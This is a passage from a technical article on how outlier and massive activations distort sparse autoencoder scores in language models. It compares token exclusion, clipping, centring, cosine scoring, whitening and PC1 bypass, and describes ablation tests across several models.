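Dropping outlier tokens from a score is not enough if they still affect its baseline. On ordinary tokens in Qwen, the SAE trained on all tokens had a total FVU of 1.4% but a content FVU of 27.8%. PC1 still hid most of the error, even though the evaluation excluded the outliers.

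The likely reason is the mean. Delisle and Tan measure variance around the average of all training tokens, and the outliers pull that average away from the ordinary ones. Let ε be the share of outlier tokens and D the distance between the average outlier and the average ordinary token. The overall mean then lies εD from the ordinary average, and the outliers create a variance of about ε(1 − ε)D² along PC1. Dividing the squared shift by this variance gives

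(εD)² / (ε(1 − ε)D²) = ε / (1 − ε)

In GPT-2, ε is 1.4% and PC1's variance is 31 times the rest, so the squared shift is about 0.44 times the variance outside PC1. Every ordinary token has this extra squared distance from the mean, so the total FVU should understate the content error by a factor of 1.44. The measured total FVU is 9.4% and the measured content error is 13.6%, which differ by about that factor. For Qwen, the same calculation gives about 17, and the measured factor is 21.

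As with probes, an analyst who excludes tokens should recalculate the mean, standard deviations and any principal components on the remaining tokens.

### Two scores for the same SAE

The Qwen-Scope SAEs show how much a reported score depends on the tokens it covers. Delisle and Tan evaluated six of them on Qwen3-8B. Because they did not know the Qwen team's cutoff, they used the three cutoffs mentioned earlier (5, 10 and 20 times the median norm). The table shows scores for three of the SAEs, with and without the 0.8% of tokens whose norms are above 10 times the median.

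| Layer | Tokens scored | Total FVU | Content FVU | Content FVU / total FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | all | 102% | 17,843% | 175 |
| 7 | without extreme norms | 24.0% | 24.7% | 1.03 |
| 18 | all | 22.5% | 2,077% | 92 |
| 18 | without extreme norms | 32.9% | 33.7% | 1.02 |
| 30 | all | 7.4% | 29.5% | 4.0 |
| 30 | without extreme norms | 28.3% | 30.8% | 1.09 |

Excluding 0.8% of tokens brings the ratio close to 1 at every layer, but the total FVU improves at layer 7 and gets worse at layers 18 and 30. The direction varies because exclusion reduces both the error and the variance it is divided by. At layer 7, the SAE reconstructs outliers so badly that removing them mainly reduces the error. At layer 30, it reconstructs them well, so removing them mostly removes variance that the SAE explained easily.

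The choice of cutoff matters only at layer 30, where the outliers' norms lie between 10 and 20 times the median. With the highest cutoff, the ratio at that layer is still 4.0.

These results also hint at the cutoff that the Qwen team used but did not report. The SAE at layer 30 handles outliers well, unlike those at the two earlier layers, which suggests that its training data included outliers. If the team applied the same multiple of the median at every layer, that multiple was probably higher than 10.

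### Which claims exclusion supports

Exclusion is sound when the claim is about ordinary tokens and every step of the analysis uses only those tokens. A statement such as "this SAE explains 75% of the variance in ordinary words at layer 7" is then complete, even though the SAE would fail on the BOS token, because the claim doesn't cover that token.

The same SAE is unsuitable for experiments that replace activations at every position. The GPT-2 result shows that excluding less than 2% of the training data can more than triple the model's perplexity in such an experiment. An analyst who compares feature importance in this damaged model may be measuring how each feature affects a broken attention sink.

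An analyst can avoid the damage by inserting the reconstruction only at ordinary tokens and keeping the original vectors elsewhere. The analyst must then apply the detection rule from training while the model runs. This is easy if the only outlier is the BOS token, but harder if outliers also occur on later words. The resulting loss is measured on a mixture of reconstructed and original activations, so a report should give the share of positions that the SAE replaced.

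Lieberum and colleagues mask special tokens when they average their evaluation results. Such a mask determines which predictions count towards the score, but if the SAE replaces the BOS token's vector, a bad reconstruction there would still harm the predictions after it. A description of the method therefore needs to state which positions the SAE replaces as well as which ones are scored.

Some uses of an SAE don't depend on how it handles the excluded tokens. The Qwen team compares benchmarks using only the features active at the last token of each question. A filter that mainly removes first tokens should have little effect on this comparison, unless the last token is itself an outlier. For steering, the team adds a feature's direction to the original residual stream, so poor reconstruction of the first token does no direct harm.

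Claims about the whole model are harder to defend. An account of how GPT-2 completes a sentence is incomplete if it leaves out the token that receives more than half of the attention. An analyst can still make a narrower claim by treating that token's vector as a fixed input and explaining what the rest of the model does with it. This is often reasonable because massive activations are nearly constant across texts, but not in a study of why heads become inactive or what happens when the sink changes.

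### Control tokens in chat models

Excluding all special tokens is riskier in chat models than in models trained only on running text. A chat prompt contains control tokens that mark where each message starts and ends and who is speaking. Some of these may be outliers, but others are important to study. For example, a filter for special tokens would have removed the decision token in Reblitz-Richardson's work on refusal.

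Results from Li, Ye and colleagues give some idea of how SAEs perform on these tokens. They compared two ways of training SAEs on the same kind of conversations. One joined conversations together and cut them into blocks of 2,048 tokens, while the other processed each conversation separately. The table gives results for layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, converted from a logarithmic scale. The last column compares how much the SAE changes the model's predictions at control tokens with how much it changes them at all tokens.

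| Training method | Squared error on special tokens, relative to all tokens | Change in predictions on special tokens, relative to all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Joined blocks | 20 times | 12 times |
| Separate conversations, at most 2,048 tokens each | 5 times | 22 times |

An average over all tokens therefore hides much larger errors on special tokens. Processing conversations separately reduced the squared error on special tokens by a factor of six and the change in predictions at those tokens by a factor of 1.8. The second ratio in the table is still higher for this method because predictions at other tokens improved even more.

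The researchers attribute the improvement to the absence of unrelated earlier text, but outlier tokens could also explain it. A block of joined conversations has only one first position, so the SAE trained on separate conversations of the same total length is trained on more first-position outliers. The first token of a chat prompt is also usually a control token. Scoring it separately from the other control tokens would show how much this contributes.

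They also tested steering on 1,010 instructions, using features linked to special tokens. Strengths from 15 to 50 made answers more relevant and engaging, while strengths above 100 led to repetition. The researchers suggest that these features are involved in reasoning, but a change in output quality does not show what a feature normally does. The result is still a good reason not to treat control tokens as mere formatting.

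For chat models, it is safer to select outliers by norm and report control tokens as a separate group. Selecting by norm removes control tokens with extreme vectors and keeps those with ordinary ones. An analyst studying a particular control token should check its norm directly.

### When every token is extreme

Excluding tokens does not help when the extreme values occur in every token. OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes such a case in Bird-MAE, a model trained on birdsong. About 80% of the features in an SAE trained on its activations were dead, meaning they never activated.

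The cause was a single coordinate out of 1,024, which ranged from about 2,550 to 4,625 across 300,000 activation vectors while the others mostly stayed between −10 and 10. This outlier dimension gives every vector a similarly large norm, so a cutoff of ten times the median norm would remove none of them. A lower cutoff would discard some tokens but leave the outlier dimension in the rest.

The group solved the problem by recording activations after the normalisation step before a feed-forward block. The model's learned scale factor for the coordinate is close to zero there, so the large value almost disappears. SAE training then worked normally. However, the new SAE describes the input to that block, so its score is not comparable with the score of an SAE trained on the residual stream.

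## Clipping and reweighting

Clipping and reweighting limit the influence of extreme values but keep every token, so researchers don't have to decide which tokens to drop. Clipping replaces any value beyond a set limit with the limit itself, while reweighting changes how much each token or direction contributes. Most versions alter the vectors, which matters when the results are put back into the model.

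### Capping a coordinate or the whole vector

An analyst can cap single coordinates or the norm of the whole vector, and RMSNorm turns the results into very different inputs for the next layer. For a token with the vector (1000, 1, 1, 1) and a limit of 10, capping coordinates gives (10, 1, 1, 1), while capping the norm gives about (10, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Before any learned scaling, RMSNorm turns the first into about (1.97, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and the second into about (2, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002).

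| Cap | Vector | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1000, 1, 1, 1) | (2.000, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002) |
| On each coordinate | (10, 1, 1, 1) | (1.97, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) |
| On the norm | (10, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) | (2.000, 0.002, 0.002, 0.002) |

The coordinate cap does not touch the three small entries, yet the next layer would read them about 100 times larger than before. The norm cap multiplies the whole vector by one factor:

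capped vector = x · min(1, c / ‖x‖)

Here c is the limit. Capping the norm doesn't change a vector's direction and, as Shi and colleagues point out, RMSNorm changes only a vector's length, apart from its learned scale factors. The next layer therefore receives the same input with or without the cap.

Capping each coordinate does more damage when massive activations occupy several coordinates. A cap of 10 turns the earlier outlier token (1000, 500, 2, −1) into (10, 10, 2, −1), which RMSNorm rescales to (1.40, 1.40, 0.28, −0.14). The cap changes the ratio between the two large entries from 2:1 to 1:1, and that ratio gives a sink its fixed key.

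In a running model, even the norm cap is safe for only one step. Suppose the next block adds 1 to the second coordinate. Without a cap, the vector becomes (1000, 2, 1, 1), and the layer after that reads the second entry as 0.004. With the norm cap, the vector becomes (10, 1.01, 0.01, 0.01), and the layer reads that entry as 0.20, which is 50 times as large. The late block that cancels massive activations causes a worse problem. If it adds −999 to the first coordinate, that coordinate returns to a normal value of 1 in the original vector but becomes −989 in the capped one, a large negative outlier in place of a positive one. An analyst who caps norms should do so only for the measurement, and restore the original length before returning a vector to the model.

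The masking experiment by Shi and colleagues avoids this problem because it changes only the attention block's input. The full vector stays in the residual stream, where the late blocks can still cancel it.

Capping a coordinate can work well for a statistic that never goes back into the model. In the steering example with polite and rude texts, capping the outlier coordinate at 10 reduces its two group averages from 8 and 5 to 0.08 and 0.05, and raises the steering vector's cosine similarity to the concept from 0.16 to above 0.99.

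The clipping limit also has to be low enough, and a threshold that reliably detects outliers can be far too high. A common detection cutoff is 10 times the ordinary norm. If one outlier among 128 tokens is capped at that level, at least 44% of the total squared norm still lies along one direction, by the theorem of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues. The minimum falls to 16% with a cap at 5 times the ordinary norm and to 7% with a cap at 3 times.

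### A clipping test that could hardly fail

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, used clipping as a robustness check. They compare eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters by internal measures instead of benchmark scores. One is the participation ratio, and another is the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / K

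Here pᵢ is the share of variance along the i-th principal component, and K is the number of components. The researchers divide the participation ratio by K too, so both measures range from 1/K, when all variance lies along one direction, to 1.

To test whether a few extreme coordinates determined the results, they took 2,048 token vectors per model and found the five coordinates with the most variance. They clipped each one at three standard deviations from its mean and recalculated both measures. The order of the models did not change (rank correlation 1.00), and the participation ratio curves before and after clipping were indistinguishable.

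This is weaker evidence than it looks, because clipping at three standard deviations changes little in both likely cases. If a coordinate varies widely on all tokens and its values are roughly normal, clipping changes only 0.3% of them and lowers the variance by 0.5%. If the coordinate is extreme on only a few tokens, they raise the standard deviation and therefore the limit. In the earlier probe example, with one value of 1,000 among 128 tokens, the mean is 7.8 and the standard deviation is 88, so the limit is 272. After clipping, the outlier still creates more than 500 times as much variance as all the ordinary variation. Once a tenth of the tokens are outliers, clipping has no effect because the limit is at least as high as the outlier values.

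The test also used the last layer, where massive activations have usually faded. The largest coordinate there held about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five held 19%. In the middle layers of all eight models, both measures were at their lower bound, so one direction held essentially all the variance. Chakraborty and colleagues interpret this as a bottleneck in the model's processing, but they did not repeat the clipping test in those layers.

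The check does support the narrow conclusion that rare extreme values on five coordinates do not determine the models' order at the last layer. A stricter version would set the clipping limit using the median and the median absolute deviation. In the example above, a limit of three scaled deviations would be about 3 instead of 272. For coordinates that are large on every token, dropping or standardising would be a better test than clipping.

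### Subtracting the mean

Mean-centring subtracts the average activation vector from every token's vector. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) explains when an SAE needs it. The researchers wanted to know why SAEs with identical settings had almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules.

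The cause is outlier dimensions that are large and nearly constant on all tokens. Before training, the SAE's biases are zero, so the input to a feature with weights w is

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

If one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary by about 1, the large coordinate adds about the same amount to a feature's input on every token, and only the contribution from the other coordinates depends on the content. An initial weight of +0.01 on the large coordinate adds about 10 to the input, so the feature is active on every token. An initial weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the feature is dead before training begins.

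Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. They derive the share of features whose input is negative on every one of N tokens:

share dead = Φ(−C / γ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for N = 100,000. The share is 20% at γ = 5 and 39% at γ = 15, and it approaches 50% for very large γ. In a TopK SAE, many other features have positive inputs but never reach the top k. The total share is approximately Φ(t − C / γ), where t depends on the proportion of features that can be active at once. With 64 active features out of 8,192, t is 2.42, and the total share is 98% at γ = 15.

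AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and 98% of its SAE features were indeed dead at the start. Mean-centring reduced this share to under 5%, and from 83% to nearly zero in the protein model ESM3. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, images, proteins and genomes, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the first kind of death and 0.89 with the second. The formula overestimates the first kind on some layers because rare large values in real activations can activate a feature that would be dead if activations were normally distributed.

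An SAE can in principle learn the mean through its bias, but at high γ this takes too long. On synthetic data with γ of at least 30, the bias had moved only 50% to 70% of the way to the mean after two million training steps, and 75% to 90% of features were still dead. Simon and colleagues therefore set the bias to the centre of the activations before training, which adds no computation when the SAE runs. They use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, because it worked better than the mean on some models.

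Centring also helped the features capture known biological concepts. In ESM3, a centred SAE with 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 features captured 73.

None of this solves the problem of outlier tokens, because subtracting the same vector from every token leaves all distances and variances unchanged. PC1 stays as dominant as before. In the example of a coordinate that is 1,000 on one token in 128, centring reduces the outlier only to 992. γ for that coordinate is 7.8 / 88, or 0.09, so a model with a low γ can still have outlier tokens. GPT-2, for example, has a low γ and hardly any dead features despite its dominant PC1. Delisle and Tan subtracted the mean before training each of their SAEs and still found the misleading scores and unstable rankings described earlier.

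Centring can also fail to prevent dead features. In the genomic model Evo1, 73% of features were still dead at the start of training with centring, and about 58% were dead at the end. Four of the model's 4,096 principal components hold 99% of the variance, so only features that point along those directions can reach the top k. Bird-MAE, the birdsong model from the previous section, may have both a large offset and variance concentrated in a few directions. Centring would remove an offset of several thousand from its extreme coordinate, but that coordinate would still span about 2,000, compared with about 20 for most of the others.

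### Scoring features by direction

Another way to reweight tokens is to change how an SAE decides which features are active. The usual score is a dot product, which grows with the token's norm. A feature that perfectly matches a token of norm 10 scores 10, while one that barely matches a token of norm 1,000, with a cosine of 0.05, scores 50. If the SAE keeps only a limited number of the highest scores across tokens, it will choose the poor match over the perfect one.

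Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, replace the dot product with

score = eᵇ · ‖x‖ᵃ · cos(x, w) + bias

Here x is the activation after subtracting the SAE's learned centre, and a and b are learned. With a = 1 the score is a dot product, up to a constant factor, and with a = 0 it doesn't depend on the norm. Training can set a anywhere in between. On Qwen3-8B, when all features shared one exponent, it settled at 0.26. When each feature had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5. With an exponent of 0.26 and the constants left out, the good match in the example scores 1.8 and the poor one 0.3.

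The main comparison used layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, 500 million tokens of web text and SAEs with 65,536 features. The standard and cosine versions explained the same share of variance, about 77%. The researchers also tested how well the best single feature could classify texts in eight data sets. With separate exponents, average accuracy over three training runs rose by 14.6 percentage points, from 66.7% to 81.3%. The gains were largest for recognising languages and programming code, but still averaged 9.1 points on the other data sets. The standard SAE did better only on sentiment, by 3.5 points, possibly because the norm carries useful information there.

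Reweighting tokens in the training loss had much less effect. Naihin and Stambler rebalanced the standard SAE's loss so that tokens with large and small norms had equal influence on the SAE's weights, but this closed only 1.9% to 6.8% of the accuracy gap. Large norms still determined which features were selected, because the SAE selects features before the loss is computed.

The researchers conclude that the standard SAE never learns many of the features behind the gain. Of its 64,450 active features, only 8,661 had a close match in the cosine SAE. The rest had 86% of their activity on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. When they limited both SAEs to matched features, the accuracy gap shrank to 2.0 points.

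Another of their experiments fits this conclusion less well. They swapped the scoring rules of trained SAEs without changing the weights. Classification accuracy depended on the rule used for reading, while reconstruction quality depended on the rule used in training. If a standard SAE classifies better when read with the cosine score, many of the useful directions must already be in it. Researchers with an existing SAE could therefore try the cosine score for classification before training a new one.

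It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from massive activations and how much from ordinary differences in norm. On the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, the standard SAE's reconstructions were 9.5 times too long, and its error was 185 times the variance within that quarter. Naihin and Stambler reconcile this with the good overall score by noting that the variance within the quarter is small compared with the total, but it would have to be at least 200 times smaller. Any outlier tokens belong to that quarter, and at the same layer of the base version of this model, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 holds 99.1% of the variance. With them included, the quarter should have more variance than the full set of tokens. The two scores may therefore cover different tokens or average them differently. Repeating the comparison without the 0.8% of tokens with extreme norms would show whether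 cosine scoring also helps on ordinary text.

The method has limits in other settings too. An SAE with a pure cosine score and no learned scale had 97% dead features and explained less than 1% of the variance, because the scores were too small to rebuild long vectors. On Gemma-2-2B the accuracy gain was only 3.4 points. Cosine scoring lost its advantage in deep layers of three models that use LayerNorm, which, unlike RMSNorm, subtracts the average entry. Random changes in norm reduced the explained variance of cosine scoring by 4.5% to 5.8%, compared with 1.8% to 3.4% for the standard SAE.

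### Rescaling compared on the same models

Delisle and Tan compared several ways of rescaling activations before SAE training. They undid the rescaling before measuring the error, so all results are in the original units and include all tokens. The table gives the content FVU, averaged over three training runs. The last column is Qwen's prediction loss when its activations are replaced with the SAE's reconstructions.

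| Method | GPT-2 | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Loss, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.7% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 32.3% | 2.505 |
| Unit norm | 13.8% | 22.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Coordinate normalisation | 13.8% | 22.2% | 19.5% | 47.4% | 2.656 |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 21.8% | 20.0% | 19.6% | 2.465 |
| PC1 bypass | 13.4% | 21.9% | 19.5% | 20.2% | 2.465 |

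The standard and whitened SAEs use at most 64 numbers per token. The bypass SAE uses 63 features plus one number for PC1. The two normalisation methods have a slightly larger budget because they need one or two extra numbers to restore the original scale, but in most cases they still did no better than the standard SAE.

### Dividing by the norm

Unit-norm scaling subtracts the mean from each vector and divides the result by its norm. Coordinate normalisation also subtracts the average of each vector's own entries first, as OpenAI did for its GPT-2 SAEs.

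Both methods change the training loss so that the SAE minimises each token's relative error, and a token with 100 times the usual norm no longer counts 10,000 times as much. For example, suppose an SAE misses 20% of the squared length of 99 ordinary tokens and 0.01% of that of one outlier, which is 100 times as long. In the original units, the outlier dominates and the FVU is 0.2%. With every vector scaled to length 1, the FVU is 19.8%, close to the 20% missed on ordinary tokens.

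The same choice affects published scores. For one OpenAI SAE on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that content FVU was 1.03 times total FVU in normalised units but 10.9 times in the original units.

The disadvantage is that restoring the original lengths also scales up the errors. An error of 0.03 on a vector of length 1 becomes 0.3 for an ordinary token of norm 10, but 30 for an outlier of norm 1,000. This probably explains why coordinate normalisation raised content FVU from 32.3% to 47.4% in Qwen, whose outliers are especially large. Delisle and Tan do not report this SAE's error on ordinary tokens alone, so the extra error may come mostly from outliers. The extra error still affects the model, because prediction loss rose by 0.15 nats compared with the standard SAE.

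Simon and colleagues found a similar trade-off with LayerNorm scaling on ESM3. Scaling reduced dead features to about 20%, compared with about 75% for the standard SAE by the end of training, but the SAE with scaling captured fewer biological concepts.

### Whitening

Whitening rotates activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, so that all directions have equal variance. Directions with almost no variance would then be enlarged enormously, so Delisle and Tan add a small constant to each variance:

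yᵢ = (vᵢ · (x − μ)) / √(λᵢ + ε), with ε = λ₁ / 10,000

Here vᵢ is the i-th principal direction and λᵢ the variance along it.

The constant ε matters a lot when PC1 is extreme. In Qwen, all the other directions together have only about 0.1% as much variance as PC1, so most of them have a variance far below ε. Regularised whitening enlarges these directions by nearly the same factor, about 100 times as much as PC1, so they keep their relative sizes. PC1's share of the variance falls from 99.9% to roughly 10%. In this model, regularised whitening therefore works more like a softer version of removing PC1 than like true whitening, which fits the nearly equal results of the two methods in the table.

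The whitened SAE has lower content error but larger errors along PC1. Whitening weakens the training incentive to reconstruct PC1 precisely, and undoing it enlarges the errors along PC1 the most. In Qwen, the whitened SAE's total FVU was 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, although its prediction loss was lower. A researcher who compared only total FVU would therefore choose the standard SAE, even though it harms the model's predictions more.

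Whitening also worked for Evo1, where it eliminated the dead features that remained after centring. Simon and colleagues recommend it when the effective rank after centring is below about 2% of the number of coordinates. According to Delisle and Tan, earlier work by Saraswatula and Klindt found that whitening improves classification from SAE features but makes reconstruction less accurate. The main risk is that it gives weight to directions that vary very little, whether or not the model uses them. A whitened error therefore suits a study meant to treat directions equally, but it is a poor estimate of how much of the original variance an SAE explains.

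### Taking PC1 out and putting it back

PC1 bypass splits each activation into two parts. The SAE sees only the part outside PC1, and the analyst later adds the original PC1 part to its output:

x̂ = μ + SAE(x − μ − p) + p, with p = (v₁ · (x − μ)) v₁

Here v₁ is the direction of PC1. The model gets back the exact PC1 signal that its attention sinks depend on, and the SAE uses no features to represent it. The method drops no tokens and needs no norm threshold.

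In the models where the most important features recurred unusually rarely, bypass raised the share of the top 50 that recurred in another training run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. It also reduced content FVU in all nine models tested, by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the others. For these figures, the bypass SAE was allowed 64 features plus the PC1 number. With one feature fewer, it kept 99.4% of the improvement in Qwen and 68% to 80% in three other models, so the extra number explains only a small part of the gain.

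Most of the gain in Qwen came from the outlier tokens, where the mean squared error outside PC1 fell from about 21,000 to 2,500. On ordinary tokens it fell from 1,167 to 989. In GPT-2, ordinary tokens accounted for 84% of the improvement. Bypass also reduced the increase in loss caused by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. In Qwen, the increase was 0.115 nats with the standard SAE and 0.065 with bypass. In the other eight models, bypass shrank the increase by 0.6% to 10.6%.

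Removing one direction was usually enough. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised sharing among the top 50 features from 4% to 86%. Removing two components gave 90%, and removing 5 to 50 gave between 74% and 84%. The method also raised sharing from about 3% to between 83% and 93% in crosscoders, which are SAEs that reconstruct two sets of activations together, such as those from two layers or two stages of training. Scaling each set separately or bypassing a random direction had no comparable effect, so the benefit comes specifically from removing PC1.

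Bypass helps little or not at all in some cases. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 is weak and the top features were already reproducible, sharing fell from 96% to 92%. In DINOv2, an image model where PC1 holds 96% of the variance, bypass reduced content FVU only from 34.3% to 33.3%, and the share of all features that recurred fell from 29% to 17%. In GPT-2, adding coordinate normalisation to bypass raised content FVU to 14.7%, worse than either method alone.

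A bypass SAE also cannot show how a model forms or uses an attention sink, because it copies the PC1 part of the activation without explaining it. The exact copy makes its total FVU look even better than a standard SAE's, so a report should give the content FVU.

### Choosing a method

An analyst can reverse some of these changes by adding back the mean or the PC1 component, restoring a saved norm, or undoing whitening. Clipping is reversible only if the analyst also saves what it removed, because vectors of norm 1,000 and 5,000 both end up at the limit. Even a reversible change affects which errors the SAE makes, and reversing it can make those errors larger.

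| Method | Keeps | Discards | Suitable target quantity | Effect when the tool is used inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate cap | small entries | size and ratios of extreme entries | averages and variances with limited influence from single values | changes the direction that the next layer reads |
| Norm cap | each token's direction | length beyond the limit | averages in which no token can dominate | leaves the next layer's input unchanged but distorts later ones, unless the length is restored |
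| Mean-centring | all distances and variances | the offset shared by all tokens | the same variance and FVU as before | harmless once the mean is added back |
| Unit norm | direction from the mean | length, unless saved | average relative error per token | enlarges errors on outlier tokens |
| Cosine scoring | the full activation as the reconstruction target | most of the norm's influence on which features are active | how well single features match concepts | works at the original scale but is sensitive to changes in norm |
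| Whitening | all directions | differences in variance between them | error with directions weighted more equally | can lower prediction loss but raises the error along PC1 |
| PC1 bypass | the exact PC1 part | any explanation of PC1 | content FVU and features outside PC1 | preserves the signal for attention sinks |

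## Testing whether behaviour depends on what was removed

Researchers can establish whether a model's output depends on its extreme activations only by changing those activations while the model runs and measuring the output. Recording them is not enough, even when they account for a large share of the variance. In GPT-2, zeroing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions, whereas zeroing five hidden units in Llama-3-8B raised perplexity fifteenfold.

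### Four edits

Suppose a coordinate lies between 950 and 1,050 on the first token of every 128-token text, and between −1 and 1 on all other tokens. A researcher can replace it in three ways:

| Edit | First token | Other tokens | What the edit removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 to 1,050 | −1 to 1 | nothing |
| Delete | 0 | 0 | the value itself |
| Replace with the overall mean | 7.8 | 7.8 | all differences between tokens |
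| Replace with the mean at that position | 1,000 | 0 | differences between texts |

If deleting the value and replacing it with the overall mean both damage the predictions, but replacing it with the position mean does not, the model depends on a large value at the first token but not on how that value varies between texts. The value then works like a fixed bias. If replacing it with the position mean also damages the predictions, the model depends on something that differs between texts.

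The fourth edit is a control that removes a random direction from every vector, to test whether such edits generally disrupt the model. This control is weak because it barely changes an outlier vector. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 coordinates, removing a random direction typically moves a vector of length 1,000 by about 1,000 / √4,096, or 16. A stricter control would move the vector as far as the main edit does, but in a random direction.

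### Zeroing massive activations or fixing them at their mean

Sun and colleagues (2024) compared deletion with mean replacement in two Llama 2 models. They edited the massive activations once, at the layer where they first appear, and ran the rest of the model normally. They calculated the means from 100 separate texts. The table shows average accuracy over five multiple-choice tests, on which guessing would give about 40%.

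| Edit | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The models' predictions depend on these values being present, but not on how they vary between texts. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest value averages 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141 between texts. That standard deviation is about 700 times the median activation magnitude of 0.2, large enough to dominate a calculation of variance, yet the model predicts equally well when this variation is removed. RMSNorm probably explains part of this, because it preserves little more than the ratio between the massive activations.

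As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of roughly median size, which did no harm. But this changed each value by only about 0.2, so it does not show how the model would respond to changing other activations by as much as the extreme ones.

### Replacing PC1

Delisle and Tan ran a similar comparison on PC1 in the middle layer of eight models. They replaced every token's coefficient along PC1 and left the other directions unchanged. The table gives the prediction loss in nats per token.

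| Model | Unedited | PC1 at overall mean | PC1 at position mean | PC2 removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 4.22 | 3.94 |
| Pythia-160M | 3.98 | 4.20 | 4.05 | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.15 | 3.69 | 3.29 | 3.17 | 3.16 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 | 3.05 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.75 | 2.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
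| Gemma-2-2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 | 2.98 | 3.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.67 | 2.76 |

The overall mean and the mean used in the Llama 2 experiment cover different tokens, which would explain why replacing outliers with the first caused damage and replacing them with the second did not. Sun and colleagues averaged only the massive activations, so the replacement was about as large as the original value. Delisle and Tan averaged all tokens, nearly all of them ordinary, so their replacement removes almost the whole outlier, much as deletion would. The term "mean ablation" could describe either experiment, so readers also need to know which tokens were averaged.

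In GPT-2, Llama and the two Gemma models, substituting the position mean undoes at least 98% of the damage, as one would expect from a fixed bias. In Llama and Gemma, however, this result was guaranteed at the first token. Every text starts with the same BOS token, which can attend only to itself, so its vector is identical in every text and already equals its mean. The edit can change only the later tokens. GPT-2 is more informative because its texts start with different words, and using a single shared value for all of them raised the loss by 0.004 nats.

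In Qwen, by contrast, replacing the PC1 component with its overall mean raises loss by 5.87 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 350. Replacing it with its mean at each position still raises loss by 1.86 nats, which multiplies perplexity by 6.4, so the model depends on some property of PC1 that varies with the input.

That property may just be the location of the outliers. Roughly a third of Qwen's outlier tokens seem to come after the first position, at positions that vary between texts. Suppose one text in 100 has a value of 1,000 at the tenth token, and the others have values near zero there. The position mean is then about 10, so using it as the replacement changes the outlier from 1,000 to 10 and the other 99 values from near zero to 10. Part of Qwen's remaining loss may come from these in-between values, which no token has naturally. The Pythia models, where the position mean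 undoes only 26% to 74% of the damage, could have the same problem.

A better test for such models would replace values on outlier tokens with the average across outlier tokens, and values on ordinary tokens with the average across ordinary tokens. The Llama 2 experiment already did the first half. In LLaMA2-7B, the second outlier is on the first full stop or line break, wherever that comes, and holding its value constant did no harm. If the same edit returned Qwen's loss to 2.58, location alone would explain the difference.

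### Removing the value at its source

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented the massive activations from forming. At the first layer of LLaMA3 8B, they left out the feed-forward block's output for the BOS token only:

new BOS vector = old BOS vector + attention output

The BOS token's norm then stayed within twice that of other tokens, instead of reaching about 100 times theirs. The sink rate fell from 85–100% to zero, and the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations form in more than one stage. Removing one stage partly reduced the compression, and removing all of them eliminated it.

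The changes above are inside the model. In a related experiment, Delisle and Tan measured the effect on its predictions. They removed the PC1 component from the output of one early feed-forward block at every token. In a second run, they also restored the original PC1 coefficient at the middle layer. The table gives the loss for the block with the largest output along PC1.

| Model | Layer | Unedited | PC1 removed | Random direction removed | PC1 removed, then restored |
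|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2nd | 2.60 | 10.91 | 2.60 | 10.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4th | 2.58 | 10.11 | 2.58 | 10.38 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 4th | 3.15 | 3.81 | 3.15 | 3.81 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5th | 2.97 | 3.21 | 2.97 | 3.03 |
| GPT-2 | 3rd | 3.93 | 3.91 | 3.93 | 3.93 |

Llama's loss is close to 11.8, the loss of a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and far above the 4.61 from the middle-layer edit. Restoring PC1 halfway through the network repairs almost none of the damage, probably because about fifteen layers have already run without a working sink and passed errors on to ordinary tokens. The measured dependence therefore depends on which layer is edited, and a test in the middle of the network can greatly understate it.

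The largest output along PC1 comes from Llama's second layer, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues edited the first layer of a closely related model. Their edit may therefore have removed the trigger for the massive activations rather than the activations themselves. An ablation can show that a step is necessary for these activations without showing that the step produces them.

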